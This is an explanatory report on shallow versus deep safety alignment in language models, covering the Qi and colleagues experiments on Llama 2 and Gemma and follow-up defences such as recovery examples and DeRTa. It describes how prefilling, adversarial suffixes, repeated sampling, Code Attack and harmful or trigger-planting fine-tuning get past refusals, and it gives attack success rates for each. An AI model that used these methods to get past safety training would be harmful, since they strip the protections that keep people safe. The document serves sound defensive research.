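# Deep and shallow safety alignment: training objectives that reach beyond the first tokens

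## What shallow and deep safety alignment mean

Safety alignment is the part of a language model's training that makes it refuse harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Researchers call the alignment shallow if the training mainly changed the first few words of the model's answers, and deep if the model can still refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Both kinds of model refuse a harmful question that is asked plainly, so the difference rarely shows in ordinary use. It shows when an attacker, or an unlucky random draw, makes the answer begin harmfully. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, gave the two terms their present meaning.

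### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The program that runs it picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

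P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model opens with "I" with probability 0.8 and follows "I" with "cannot" with probability 0.9, its answer starts with "I cannot" 72% of the time. The model does not go back to delete tokens. Each next-token probability depends on the text so far, regardless of who wrote it.

A base model has learned only to predict text in this way. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. A base model needs further training to become an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Most of this training uses three methods.

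Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates good answers. Training raises the probability of every token in them, given the tokens before it, by minimising

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that the prompt tokens add no terms to it. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. Every token of the refusal has its own term, so the formula does not obviously favour the beginning. But the term for the thirtieth token only trains the model on what to write after twenty-nine tokens of refusal.

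Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then writes answers of its own, and each complete answer gets a single score r. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is the model as it stood before this stage, KL is a measure of how far the trained model has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, writes the safety version as a quantity to minimise: expected harm, times a weight, plus the KL distance from the base model. Harm, like reward, is a number for the finished answer.

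Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and learns from pairs directly. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, the loss is

−log σ( β log [P(c | x) / P₀(c | x)] − β log [P(r | x) / P₀(r | x)] )

with σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the trained model, compared with its starting point, comes to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. In safety data the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer a harmful one, so DPO does have harmful text in front of it during training. It uses that text only to make the harmful answer less likely relative to the refusal, and both enter the loss as wholes.

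In their standard form, none of the three has a term for what the model should write after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues attribute this gap in SFT and RLHF to the source of the training text. In SFT, people write the answers, and they have no reason to write one that starts by helping and then refuses. In RLHF, the model generates the text, and a model that has learned to open with "I cannot" hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

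### Prefills, attack success and KL divergence

The simplest way to find out what a model does after a bad opening is to write the opening for it. A chat program uses markers to show whose turn it is, and the model normally starts its answer right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A prefill is text placed after that marker, which the model must then continue as its own. Anyone who runs an openly available model can add a prefill, and some companies have sold this ability as a feature. For example, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) noted in the preprint of their paper that Anthropic's Claude then had an interface for prefilling, meant to make the model easier to steer.

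A prefilling attack starts the model's answer with words such as "Sure, here's a detailed guide." Researchers score it by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under the attack. A judge, often another language model, decides which answers count as harmful. Qi and colleagues call this share the harmfulness rate when there is no attack. The two rates can differ widely for the same model, so a low harmfulness rate is weak evidence of a low ASR.

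ASR measures conduct. The other instrument in this literature, per-token KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), compares two models' probabilities and needs no judge. Take a fixed answer, feed both models the first t − 1 tokens, and look at what each would write at position t. If the aligned model gives token v the probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), the divergence at that position is

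KL = Σᵥ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)]

It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part.

Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens at each position. At the first position, in reply to a harmful request, the aligned model writes "Sorry" with probability 0.98 and "Sure" with 0.02, while its base model has 0.30 and 0.70. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.30) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.70) ≈ 1.16 − 0.07 = 1.09. Suppose both models are then given nineteen tokens of harmful instructions as the start of the answer, and at position twenty they can either break off or continue. If the aligned model breaks off with probability 0.04 and the base model with 0.03, the divergence is about 0.0016, some seven hundred times smaller. Plotted by token position, the divergence starts high and is almost flat after that, as Qi and colleagues found when they compared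 aligned Llama 2 and Gemma models with their base models.

KL divergence measures how much an aligned model differs from its base model, but not whether the difference makes it safer. Suppose a base model is equally likely to break off a harmful answer or continue it. An aligned model that breaks off nine times in ten and one that continues nine times in ten would both have a KL divergence of 0.37 from the base model. Qi and colleagues call KL a "neutral measure" and, for this reason, also test their models with attacks.

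### The two definitions, and an extreme case

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if training adapts the base model's distribution primarily "over the very first few output tokens", enough to induce a basic refusal. They use "deep safety alignment" for the counterfactual case, in which a model can recover from "harmful starting conditions". No one has specified how many tokens count as "few". In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn the definition of shallow alignment into two conditions. The aligned model's probabilities must match the safety data up to some early position, and they must be nearly the same as the base model's beyond some later position.

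Read side by side, the definitions are not quite opposites. The first is about where two sets of probabilities differ, and the second is about what a model does. An extreme case that Qi and colleagues work through shows why they nonetheless belong together. Let h be a harmful answer to the request x, with first token h₁ and remainder h₂, h₃ and so on. By the product rule,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

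Suppose safety training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never produces this answer by itself, and a test that samples answers in the ordinary way will never find it. Yet one token further in, the training has controlled nothing. If an attacker supplies h₁, the rest follows with certainty. (In textbook probability it makes no sense to condition on an event of probability zero. A network has no such difficulty, since it returns probabilities for whatever text it receives.)

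Real training does not push probabilities all the way to zero or one, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a harmful answer is a hundred tokens long and training is meant to make it a thousand times less likely. Training could divide the probability of the first token by a thousand, or it could lower the probability of each of the hundred tokens by a little under 7%, since 0.933 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.001. A score that depends only on the probability of the complete answer would be the same in both cases. But if an attacker prefills the first fifty tokens, the first model is exactly as likely to produce the remaining fifty as it was before safety training, while the second is still about thirty times less likely to do so.

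Lowering the probability of one exact harmful string does not ensure recovery, because the model may continue with the same harmful content in other words. Young instead defines recoverability by how likely the model is to start changing course. The definition uses a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that signal an attempt to change course, and a distribution of adversarial openings. A model is recoverable down to a given depth if, at every position up to that depth and after almost every such opening, the next token is a recovery token with probability at least ε. With a probability of only 5% per position, the chance of at least one recovery token within fifty positions is about 92%. The definition does not cover whether a "Sorry" leads to an actual refusal, so it needs to be paired with a check of the finished answer.

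*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a third formalisation. It models generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and treats refusal as an absorbing state, one that the system never leaves after entering it. This guarantees that a model that has started refusing will keep refusing, which is different from guaranteeing that it can move from a harmful answer to a refusal.

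### Three things called depth

The literature uses "deep" for at least three properties, and results about one of them often get cited in support of another.

One sense of depth is how far into an answer the aligned model's output distribution still differs from its base model's. *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset for training models not to refuse harmless requests, measures "alignment depth" in this sense. It plots KL divergence along 1,000 answers, all of them refusals, and the divergence stays high for longer after training on the dataset. Because these answers contain no harmful text, the curves don't show what the model would do after such text. The shape of a curve also depends on how the model lays out its answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request and then a decision. Its divergence from an unaligned model that follows the same format is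 spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades, while its divergence from the base model, which starts answering at once, is large from the first position.

Another is the behaviour of turning back from a harmful starting state, where the answer so far is already harmful or heading that way. The third is persistence, or whether the refusals survive later fine-tuning by someone else. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls today's alignment "fundamentally shallow" partly in this sense, since fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can undo it.

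Four hypothetical models show how the three can differ. All of them refuse when someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house. A tester then prefills each model's response with the same twenty tokens of advice on breaking in.

Safety training changed Model A's behavior only on the first five tokens of its output. But its base model was trained on many forum threads in which a moderator cuts off harmful posts, so it already tends to stop partway through such text. Model A therefore recovers after starting a harmful response, even though it is identical to its base model beyond the fifth token. Young notes that a base model may already be safe or harmful at later positions, regardless of alignment.

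Model B's KL curve looks deep because its training also taught it a courteous tone and numbered lists, which make it differ from its base at every position. After the prefill, it continues giving burglary advice in that style.

Model C has learned to recover after starting a harmful answer, and does so in 98 of 100 trials. Its owner then lets a customer fine-tune it on a hundred harmful answers, and it complies in 90 of 100 trials. Similarly, the model that Qi and colleagues trained to recover remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

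Model D has the opposite strength and weakness to Model C. Its developer limits how much any later fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of its responses, so its plain refusal survives fine-tuning on the same hundred answers. The prefill still bypasses that refusal, as it did before the fine-tuning.

This report defines deep alignment by behaviour. A model is deeply aligned to the extent that it recovers once a harmful answer has begun. A KL curve is evidence about where training had an effect, and persistence is a separate desirable property that a deeply aligned model may lack. Recovery can also depend on more than the weights. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that reinserting the marker for the assistant's turn in the middle of a harmful answer brings the refusal back without retraining.

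To test for recovery, evaluators start the model from an answer that already contains harmful text and count how often it returns to a safe response. Young recommends testing at several positions in the answer, because the refusal rate from a normal start doesn't predict the recovery rate. Lyu and colleagues object that depth counted from the first token is "not the full primitive", because a few harmful words in the middle of a long refusal can also lead the model into a harmful answer.

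## The Llama 2 and Gemma experiments that found alignment in the first few tokens

Researchers suspected that alignment changes a model less than it seems to before the term "shallow safety alignment" existed. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with its users. By alignment they meant all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, of which safety is a small part. To test the hypothesis, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples involved toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded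 safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

Researchers still dispute the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only how far superficial methods can get, not that alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined, so supporters have defended the hypothesis on seemingly unrelated grounds, such as how few examples or parameter changes a model needs.

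Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured where in an answer the effects of alignment training appear. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 varied instructions, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of base and aligned models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", and others were part of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The KL divergence between the base and chat models also shrank as the answer went on.

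These were the chat model's own answers, mostly to harmless instructions, so they don't show what happens when the text so far is harmful. Qi and colleagues studied that case.

### Models, requests and judge

Qi and colleagues posted their preprint in June 2024. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the final version in 2025 and named it one of three Outstanding Papers, chosen from an initial pool of 36.

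The experiments require access to both a base model and its aligned version, which rules out most commercial models. Qi and colleagues used Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B because they considered the safety training of these two families the closest to that of leading proprietary models. The harmful requests came from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 instructions covering 11 kinds of harmful use.

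OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. An answer that gave some real help and scored 4 therefore counted as not harmful, the same as a refusal. This kept borderline cases out of the harmful count, but an answer counted as not harmful was not necessarily safe.

### Base models that continue a refusal

The aligned models almost always began their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's aligned version opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When asked how to break into someone's house, Llama wrote a 325-token refusal, and the first two words already showed that it was refusing.

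To measure the effect of those words alone, Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' responses with the start of a refusal and let the models write the rest. The table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that then got a harmful answer.

| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
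| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With no prefill, the aligned versions scored 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma), and with any of these openings both scored 0%. So five words brought a base model with no safety training to within about two percentage points of an aligned one. This happens because text that starts by declining something usually goes on declining, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue in the direction its text has already taken. On their account, shallow training only has to produce the refusal keywords, and this tendency then produces the rest of the refusal.

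How close the base models come to the aligned ones depends on the opening. The preprint's introduction stated that prefilling "I cannot fulfill" was enough to make a base model "as safe as aligned models". That was slightly too strong, since the rate was 5.4% for the base model and 0% for the aligned one. The conference version has the same figures but drops the phrase.

If safety training had only made Llama's base model start with "I cannot" 96.1% of the time, the model would give harmful answers to roughly 0.961 × 16.4 + 0.039 × 68.6 ≈ 18% of the requests. If it started with "I apologize, but I cannot" equally often, the figure would be about 5%. Both estimates assume that requests which don't get the refusal opening are as likely as any others to get harmful answers. The real aligned model scored 0%, so a change to the first half-dozen tokens accounts for most of its behaviour, though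 a change to the first two words alone is not enough.

Base models can also give harmless responses for reasons unrelated to safety. Lin and colleagues note that untuned models often repeat the question or make up new ones, which may explain some of the 31% of requests that Llama's base model did not answer harmfully. More importantly, the prefix experiment shows only that a shortcut exists. Determining whether the developers' safety training relied on it requires examining the aligned models' behavior after the opening tokens.

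### What happens after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers that didn't come from Llama 2 or Gemma. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose safety training had been removed by fine-tuning, answer all 330 HEx-PHI requests, and named the resulting dataset Harmful HEx-PHI. At each token of these answers, they computed the KL divergence between each aligned model and its base model. In both families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Because training penalizes this divergence, they describe it as a budget, most of which was used on the first few tokens.

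Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, later plotted the same kind of curve for the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The curve had the same shape, with divergence falling from about 1.8 to about 0.5. More than a quarter of the early divergence remained at late positions, so the aligned model did not become identical to the base model after a few tokens.

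The other half of the experiment measured behaviour. Qi and colleagues prefilled the first k tokens of each harmful answer and let the aligned model continue. Both aligned models went quickly from almost no harmful answers to more than 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat the exact figures are:

| Harmful tokens supplied | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 0 | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

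Nearly three quarters of the total rise came with the first five tokens. After ten, more harmful text made little difference, and beyond forty the rate fell slightly, perhaps because less of the harmful answer was left to write. If the model's safety had been spread evenly over the answer, each further stretch of harmful text should have raised the rate a little more. This result is better evidence for shallow alignment than the KL curve because it measures what the model did.

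It also limits the claim, because even at the worst depth, 43% of the continuations did not get the top harm score. Some may have been refusals and others vague or half-helpful answers, but counting 5s doesn't distinguish between them. The 57.0% is also lower than the 68.6% that the base model reached with no help. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that Llama's safety training had some effect beyond its opening words, though a much weaker one than at the start.

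### One explanation for several attacks

By 2024 researchers had found many seemingly unrelated ways to get harmful answers out of aligned models. Qi and colleagues argue that several of them share an explanation. Alignment largely affects the first few tokens of a response, so an attacker only has to get past those tokens.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's response. An adversarial suffix attack instead adds a string of odd-looking tokens to the end of a harmful request. The algorithm that searches for this string usually tries to make an opening like "Sure, here is" likely, rather than a complete harmful answer. The search would be much less useful if models regularly went on to refuse after such an opening. Using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known algorithm of this kind, Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36.5%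 of HEx-PHI requests and 65.6% of those in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. These figures are averages over the best three of ten runs, because the search sometimes fails to find a working suffix.

Repeated sampling needs no specially crafted text. The attacker asks the same question many times under different sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and keeps the most harmful answer. This succeeded on 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests against the same Llama model. A shallowly aligned model will often give a harmful answer once it misses the refusal opening, and repeated sampling makes a miss more likely. If a single draw misses the opening 2% of the time, fifty independent draws will include at least one miss about 64% of the time.

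Qi and colleagues extend the argument to fine-tuning attacks, which change the first few tokens of a model's answers the most.

Qi and colleagues do not claim that every weakness comes from shallow alignment, and one they tested probably has another source. Code Attack, which relies on inputs unlike those in safety training, succeeded against the original Llama model 82.5% of the time. A model may fail to refuse such a request because it does not recognise it as harmful, in which case being able to recover from a bad opening may not help much. This could also be partly true of adversarial suffixes, which might both force an opening and obscure what the user is asking for. Either effect could produce a harmful opening, so a better way to tell which matters more is to deepen a model's alignment and see which attacks weaken. When Qi and colleagues did this, prefilling, suffix and sampling attacks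 all became much less successful, while Code Attack still worked more than half the time.

### Why training would stop at the opening

The paper gives the informal explanation described earlier, that people don't write answers that start out harmful and then switch to refusing, and a model that refuses at once doesn't generate them either.

For reinforcement learning, the shortage gets worse as training succeeds. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 answers to harmful requests in one stage of training. If the model opens with a refusal 96% of the time, 400 answers start some other way. At 99.9%, only ten do, and not all of those will be harmful. Training therefore has fewer and fewer chances to penalise a harmful continuation, while the score for finished answers stays high throughout.

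This explains well why a shallow solution persists, but less well why the model arrives at it. Harmful openings are common early in training. Llama's base model gave harmful answers to more than two thirds of the requests, and a low reward for those answers could in principle have taught it to break off halfway. The prefix experiment suggests why the opening changes first. Once the model has written a few words of refusal, it can complete the answer using what it learned in pretraining, so a small change near the start improves the whole answer. Breaking off in the middle of fluent instructions goes against the pattern of the preceding text, so the model would have to learn it almost from scratch. Once the model has learned to refuse at the start, few harmful openings remain from which it could learn to break off.

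That explanation fits the results, but nobody has checked it on the models Qi and colleagues studied. Meta has not published Llama 2's alignment pipeline, so they could not look for harmful openings in its data or repeat the training with some added. Their explanation also leaves out direct preference optimization, whose training data includes rejected harmful answers. Later papers try to derive the effect mathematically, Young's for training objectives that score finished answers and Lyu and colleagues' for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

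### How much a KL curve can show

Per-token KL divergence has since become a common measure of alignment depth, but it is easy to overinterpret. Among other problems, it doesn't show which of two models is safer.

A falling curve is not specific to safety, since Lin and colleagues also saw the divergence fade on general instructions, where there was mostly nothing to refuse. As an answer gets longer, both models have more shared text to go on, and their predictions tend to converge. This general effect may explain some of the decline in the Llama and Gemma curves. Drawing the same curve for harmless answers is one way to check. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training models to reason about safety, does this and reports a divergence that stays high on safety data and very low on general data. That contrast makes it harder to attribute the result to a general change of style, though it doesn't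 show whether the model would recover.

A KL curve that stays high does not prove deep safety either. In *ShallowDefend*, even the unaligned model that follows the same answer format stays far from the base model at every position, so it would look deeply aligned by the KL test alone.

A high KL value at the first token could also reflect vocabulary as much as position, because an answer nearly always starts with one of a few words, such as "I" or "Sure". *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two when it compares a model with a version prompted to be safe. For each type of token, it calculates the average divergence at the positions where that token occurs, and then how far the token itself departs from that average. Bach and colleagues object that a single KL value per position hides which tokens account for it. They list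 the tokens that the base model still favours more than the aligned model does, and find mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

They also push down the probability of those tokens while the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowers the success of prefilling attacks from 47.5% to 0.2% and raises late divergence from 0.5 to about 6. The method is designed to move the model away from its base, so divergence would rise whether or not the model became safer. Only the drop in attack success shows that the change was useful.

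A nearly flat KL curve can hide a real ability to recover. Suppose that at each token of a harmful answer, a base model breaks off with probability 0.001 and its aligned version with probability 0.02. The KL divergence is about 0.04 at every position, which would be hard to tell from zero on a chart that starts above 1. Yet over a hundred tokens, the aligned model would break off at least once in 87% of answers, and the base model in fewer than 10%. These small differences accumulate over an answer, but a plot by position does not add them up. Qi and colleagues therefore needed the prefilling results, not just the KL curves, to show that Llama and Gemma fail to recover.

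Finally, KL compares only the output distributions of two models. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that the internal activations of aligned models can carry a clear signal that the text is harmful even while the models continue writing it. In such cases, the output distribution makes the alignment look shallower than what the network has learned.

### Whether the result holds beyond two small models

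Llama 2 was released in 2023 and Gemma in early 2024, and the seven-billion-parameter versions tested were small even then. Later safety training may have fixed such a simple weakness.

Bach and colleagues tested four models with 384 harmful requests from AdvBench, each with a complete affirmative opening supplied. Human raters scored the answers, again counting only a 5 as harmful. The attack succeeded on 23.0% of requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, 85.9% with Qwen 2.5 7B, 90.1% with Llama 3.1 8B and 96.1% with Qwen 3 8B. The oldest model was by far the most resistant, so the figure of just over 50% from 2024 was, if anything, mild for models of this size. (The 23.0% is not comparable with the 57.0% above, since the supplied openings were different.)

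Larger models also have this weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer were enough to lower refusal rates on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant but refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. These tests looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so they would miss a model that refused later or stopped complying without using a stock phrase.

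## Training on answers that begin harmfully and turn back

If safety data contains no answers that start harmfully and then stop, one remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues did this for Llama-2-7B-Chat with safety recovery examples, which open with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They wanted to see whether a model trained on these examples would recover from harmful openings, and whether the attacks they had blamed on shallow alignment would then succeed less often.

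### The loss and the choices behind it

The method needs triplets: a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Ordinary safety training raises P(r | x), the probability of the refusal straight after the request. Qi and colleagues also raise the probability of the same refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. They minimise

0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y | z)]

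where z is a harmless request, y is the original model's answer to it, and E is an average over the training data and the random choice of k. Both parts are ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and only the text is unusual. The harmful tokens appear purely as context. No term rewards the model for writing them, so it doesn't learn to begin harmfully and then apologise.

Half the time k, the number of tokens kept from the harmful answer, is 0. The training answer is then a plain refusal, so the model keeps practicing refusals from a normal start. Otherwise k is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. If Qi and colleagues had always cut the harmful answer after ten tokens, the model could have learned to break off only at the eleventh.

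The training used only 256 triplets, each made up of a request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Most of the requests came from an older collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and none overlapped with the test sets. The original Llama model generated the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to remove its safety training generated the harmful answers.

The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 correspond to 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones in each training batch. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, but Qi and colleagues replaced its answers with ones generated by the original model. The model already assigns those answers high probability, so this part of the loss mostly penalises drift from its normal behaviour. Answers from another source would have pulled the model towards that source's style.

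Over ten passes through the triplets, or about 160 updates, the model trained on about 2,560 safety examples. About half had a harmful opening, or roughly 13 for each value of k.

Suppose a request asks for instructions on breaking into a house, the harmful answer is 200 tokens long, and the random draw gives k = 7. The training text consists of the request, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the first seven tokens of the harmful answer (enough for a heading and the start of step one) and then, mid-sentence, "I cannot fulfill your request." On the next pass, the same triplet might get k = 0 or k = 63. Qi and colleagues point out that such text is not coherent, which helps explain why ordinary safety data lacks it.

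The loss is the sum of −log of the probability of every token from "I" onwards. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.001 and each of the next nine tokens 0.9, then "I" contributes 6.9 to the loss and the other nine together contribute 0.95. Most of the correction therefore applies to "I", the token where the answer turns back. The model needs little training on the rest of the refusal, as the prefix experiment showed.

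### What changed under attack

The table gives attack success rates before and after this training, in percent.

| Attack | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG), HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG), AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
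| Repeated sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Repeated sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| Code Attack | 82.5 | 53.5 |

The prefilling results are the clearest. A jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the test openings and a copy of Llama wrote the training openings, so the trained model had not just learned to recognize the style of the training openings. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions.

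The training weakened the suffix and sampling attacks less evenly. On HEx-PHI, the suffix attack still worked about half as often as before. On AdvBench, the share of requests without a harmful answer rose from 34% to 81%. Qi and colleagues attribute about 70% of that gain to recovery after a bad start. In one answer they print, the model agrees to help, announces a step-by-step guide to identity theft, and declines before finishing the sentence. They attribute the other 30% or so to more frequent refusals from the first word, so not all of the improvement can count as deeper alignment.

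The training seemed to reduce general performance only slightly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding changed by at most 1.3 points, and some rose. None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

Recovery examples gave little protection against someone who retrains the model on harmful data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers, the new model gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests, compared with 88.9% for the original. When the fine-tuning data planted a hidden trigger phrase, the rates were 80.0% and 90.9%. Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage to the new model than to the original. After training on dialogue summaries, the new model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests, compared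 with 23.4% for the original.

### How far recovery reaches past the training depth

Qi and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the harmful openings used in training. This is the most informative part of the experiment, because only the depth changes while the amount of training stays the same. The columns give the number of harmful tokens supplied in the test.

| Longest opening in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
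|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 8.8 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Models can recover from harmful openings longer than any they saw in training, but they do so less reliably as the openings get longer. The model trained on at most five harmful tokens coped fairly well with ten. With forty, it failed in 41.8% of cases, not very far from the original model's 57.0%. It seems to have learned something closer to "stop if the answer has only just begun" than to the general rule "stop when the text is harmful", because under the general rule the extra tokens should have made stopping easier by making the harm more obvious. When training used up to 100 tokens,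 the decline began at longer openings, though the tests did not go beyond 160 tokens.

Using recovery examples more often also made attacks less successful, but it slightly lowered the AlpacaEval win rate. When a quarter of the safety examples had a harmful opening, 14.8% of attacks with 160 supplied tokens succeeded, and the win rate was 51.2%. When all of them did, 5.2% of these attacks succeeded, and the win rate was 48.7%.

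### The model was already aligned

Without access to Llama 2's alignment pipeline, Qi and colleagues had to train the finished chat model further, which they call "inherently sub-optimal".

The version trained only on recovery examples, with no plain refusals, still gave no harmful answers from a normal start. But the model could already refuse before the experiment began, which limits the conclusions. It could also already write fluent refusals, so the new training only had to teach it to use them after a harmful opening. A base model would have to learn both to write refusals and to use them in that situation.

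Any additional safety training might also have helped, since Qi and colleagues compare the new model with the untouched chat model, not with one that received the same 160 updates on plain refusals. The results in the table above remove much of this doubt. The five-token version was trained on the same triplets for the same number of updates as the hundred-token version, yet it failed about nine times as often at forty supplied tokens, a difference that extra training alone can't explain. Finding out whether recovery examples would work as part of alignment from the beginning would require an experiment on base models.

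### "Sorry" at every position

Yuan and colleagues (2024) published such an experiment within weeks, in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. They had reached a similar diagnosis by counting where refusal words appeared. Across 800 attack prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct produced a refusal word within its first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the counts were 441 and two. Yuan and colleagues call this a refusal position bias and trace it to safety data in which "Sorry" or "I cannot" always comes first.

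They also give a reason for wanting late refusals that is unrelated to prefills. A model that decides whether to refuse at the first token can base its decision only on the request, and the purpose of some requests is disguised. Code Attack presents a harmful question as a programming exercise, and the question becomes readable only as the model fills in the code. By then, a model that can refuse only at the start can no longer refuse.

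Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), minimises the sum of two terms:

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁) − Σₜ log P("Sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The part with r is a recovery example whose cut can fall anywhere in the harmful answer, not just in its first hundred tokens. The sum trains the model to write "Sorry" next at every position in the harmful answer. A 200-token answer therefore gives the model 200 examples of turning back, instead of the one it would get from a single cut. This needs no extra text, because a language model already computes a prediction for every position in one pass. The sum does not teach the model what to write after "Sorry"; the recovery example does that. Young's later recovery penalty has a similar aim.

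(In practice not every position always counted. For the smaller models, Yuan and colleagues applied a 95% dropout rate to the "Sorry" token, which presumably means that training skipped most of these targets at random.)

The main experiments started from base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, so earlier safety training could not account for the results. The training data combined 60,000 helpful examples with 3,000 harmful requests, and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the refusals. Because each DeRTa example contains two answers, the comparison model had ordinary safety training on twice as many safety examples (6,000). Human evaluators judged the answers.

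For Llama 3 70B, the attack success rates in percent were:

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | Recovery examples added | "Sorry" sum added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompletingAttack | 95.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
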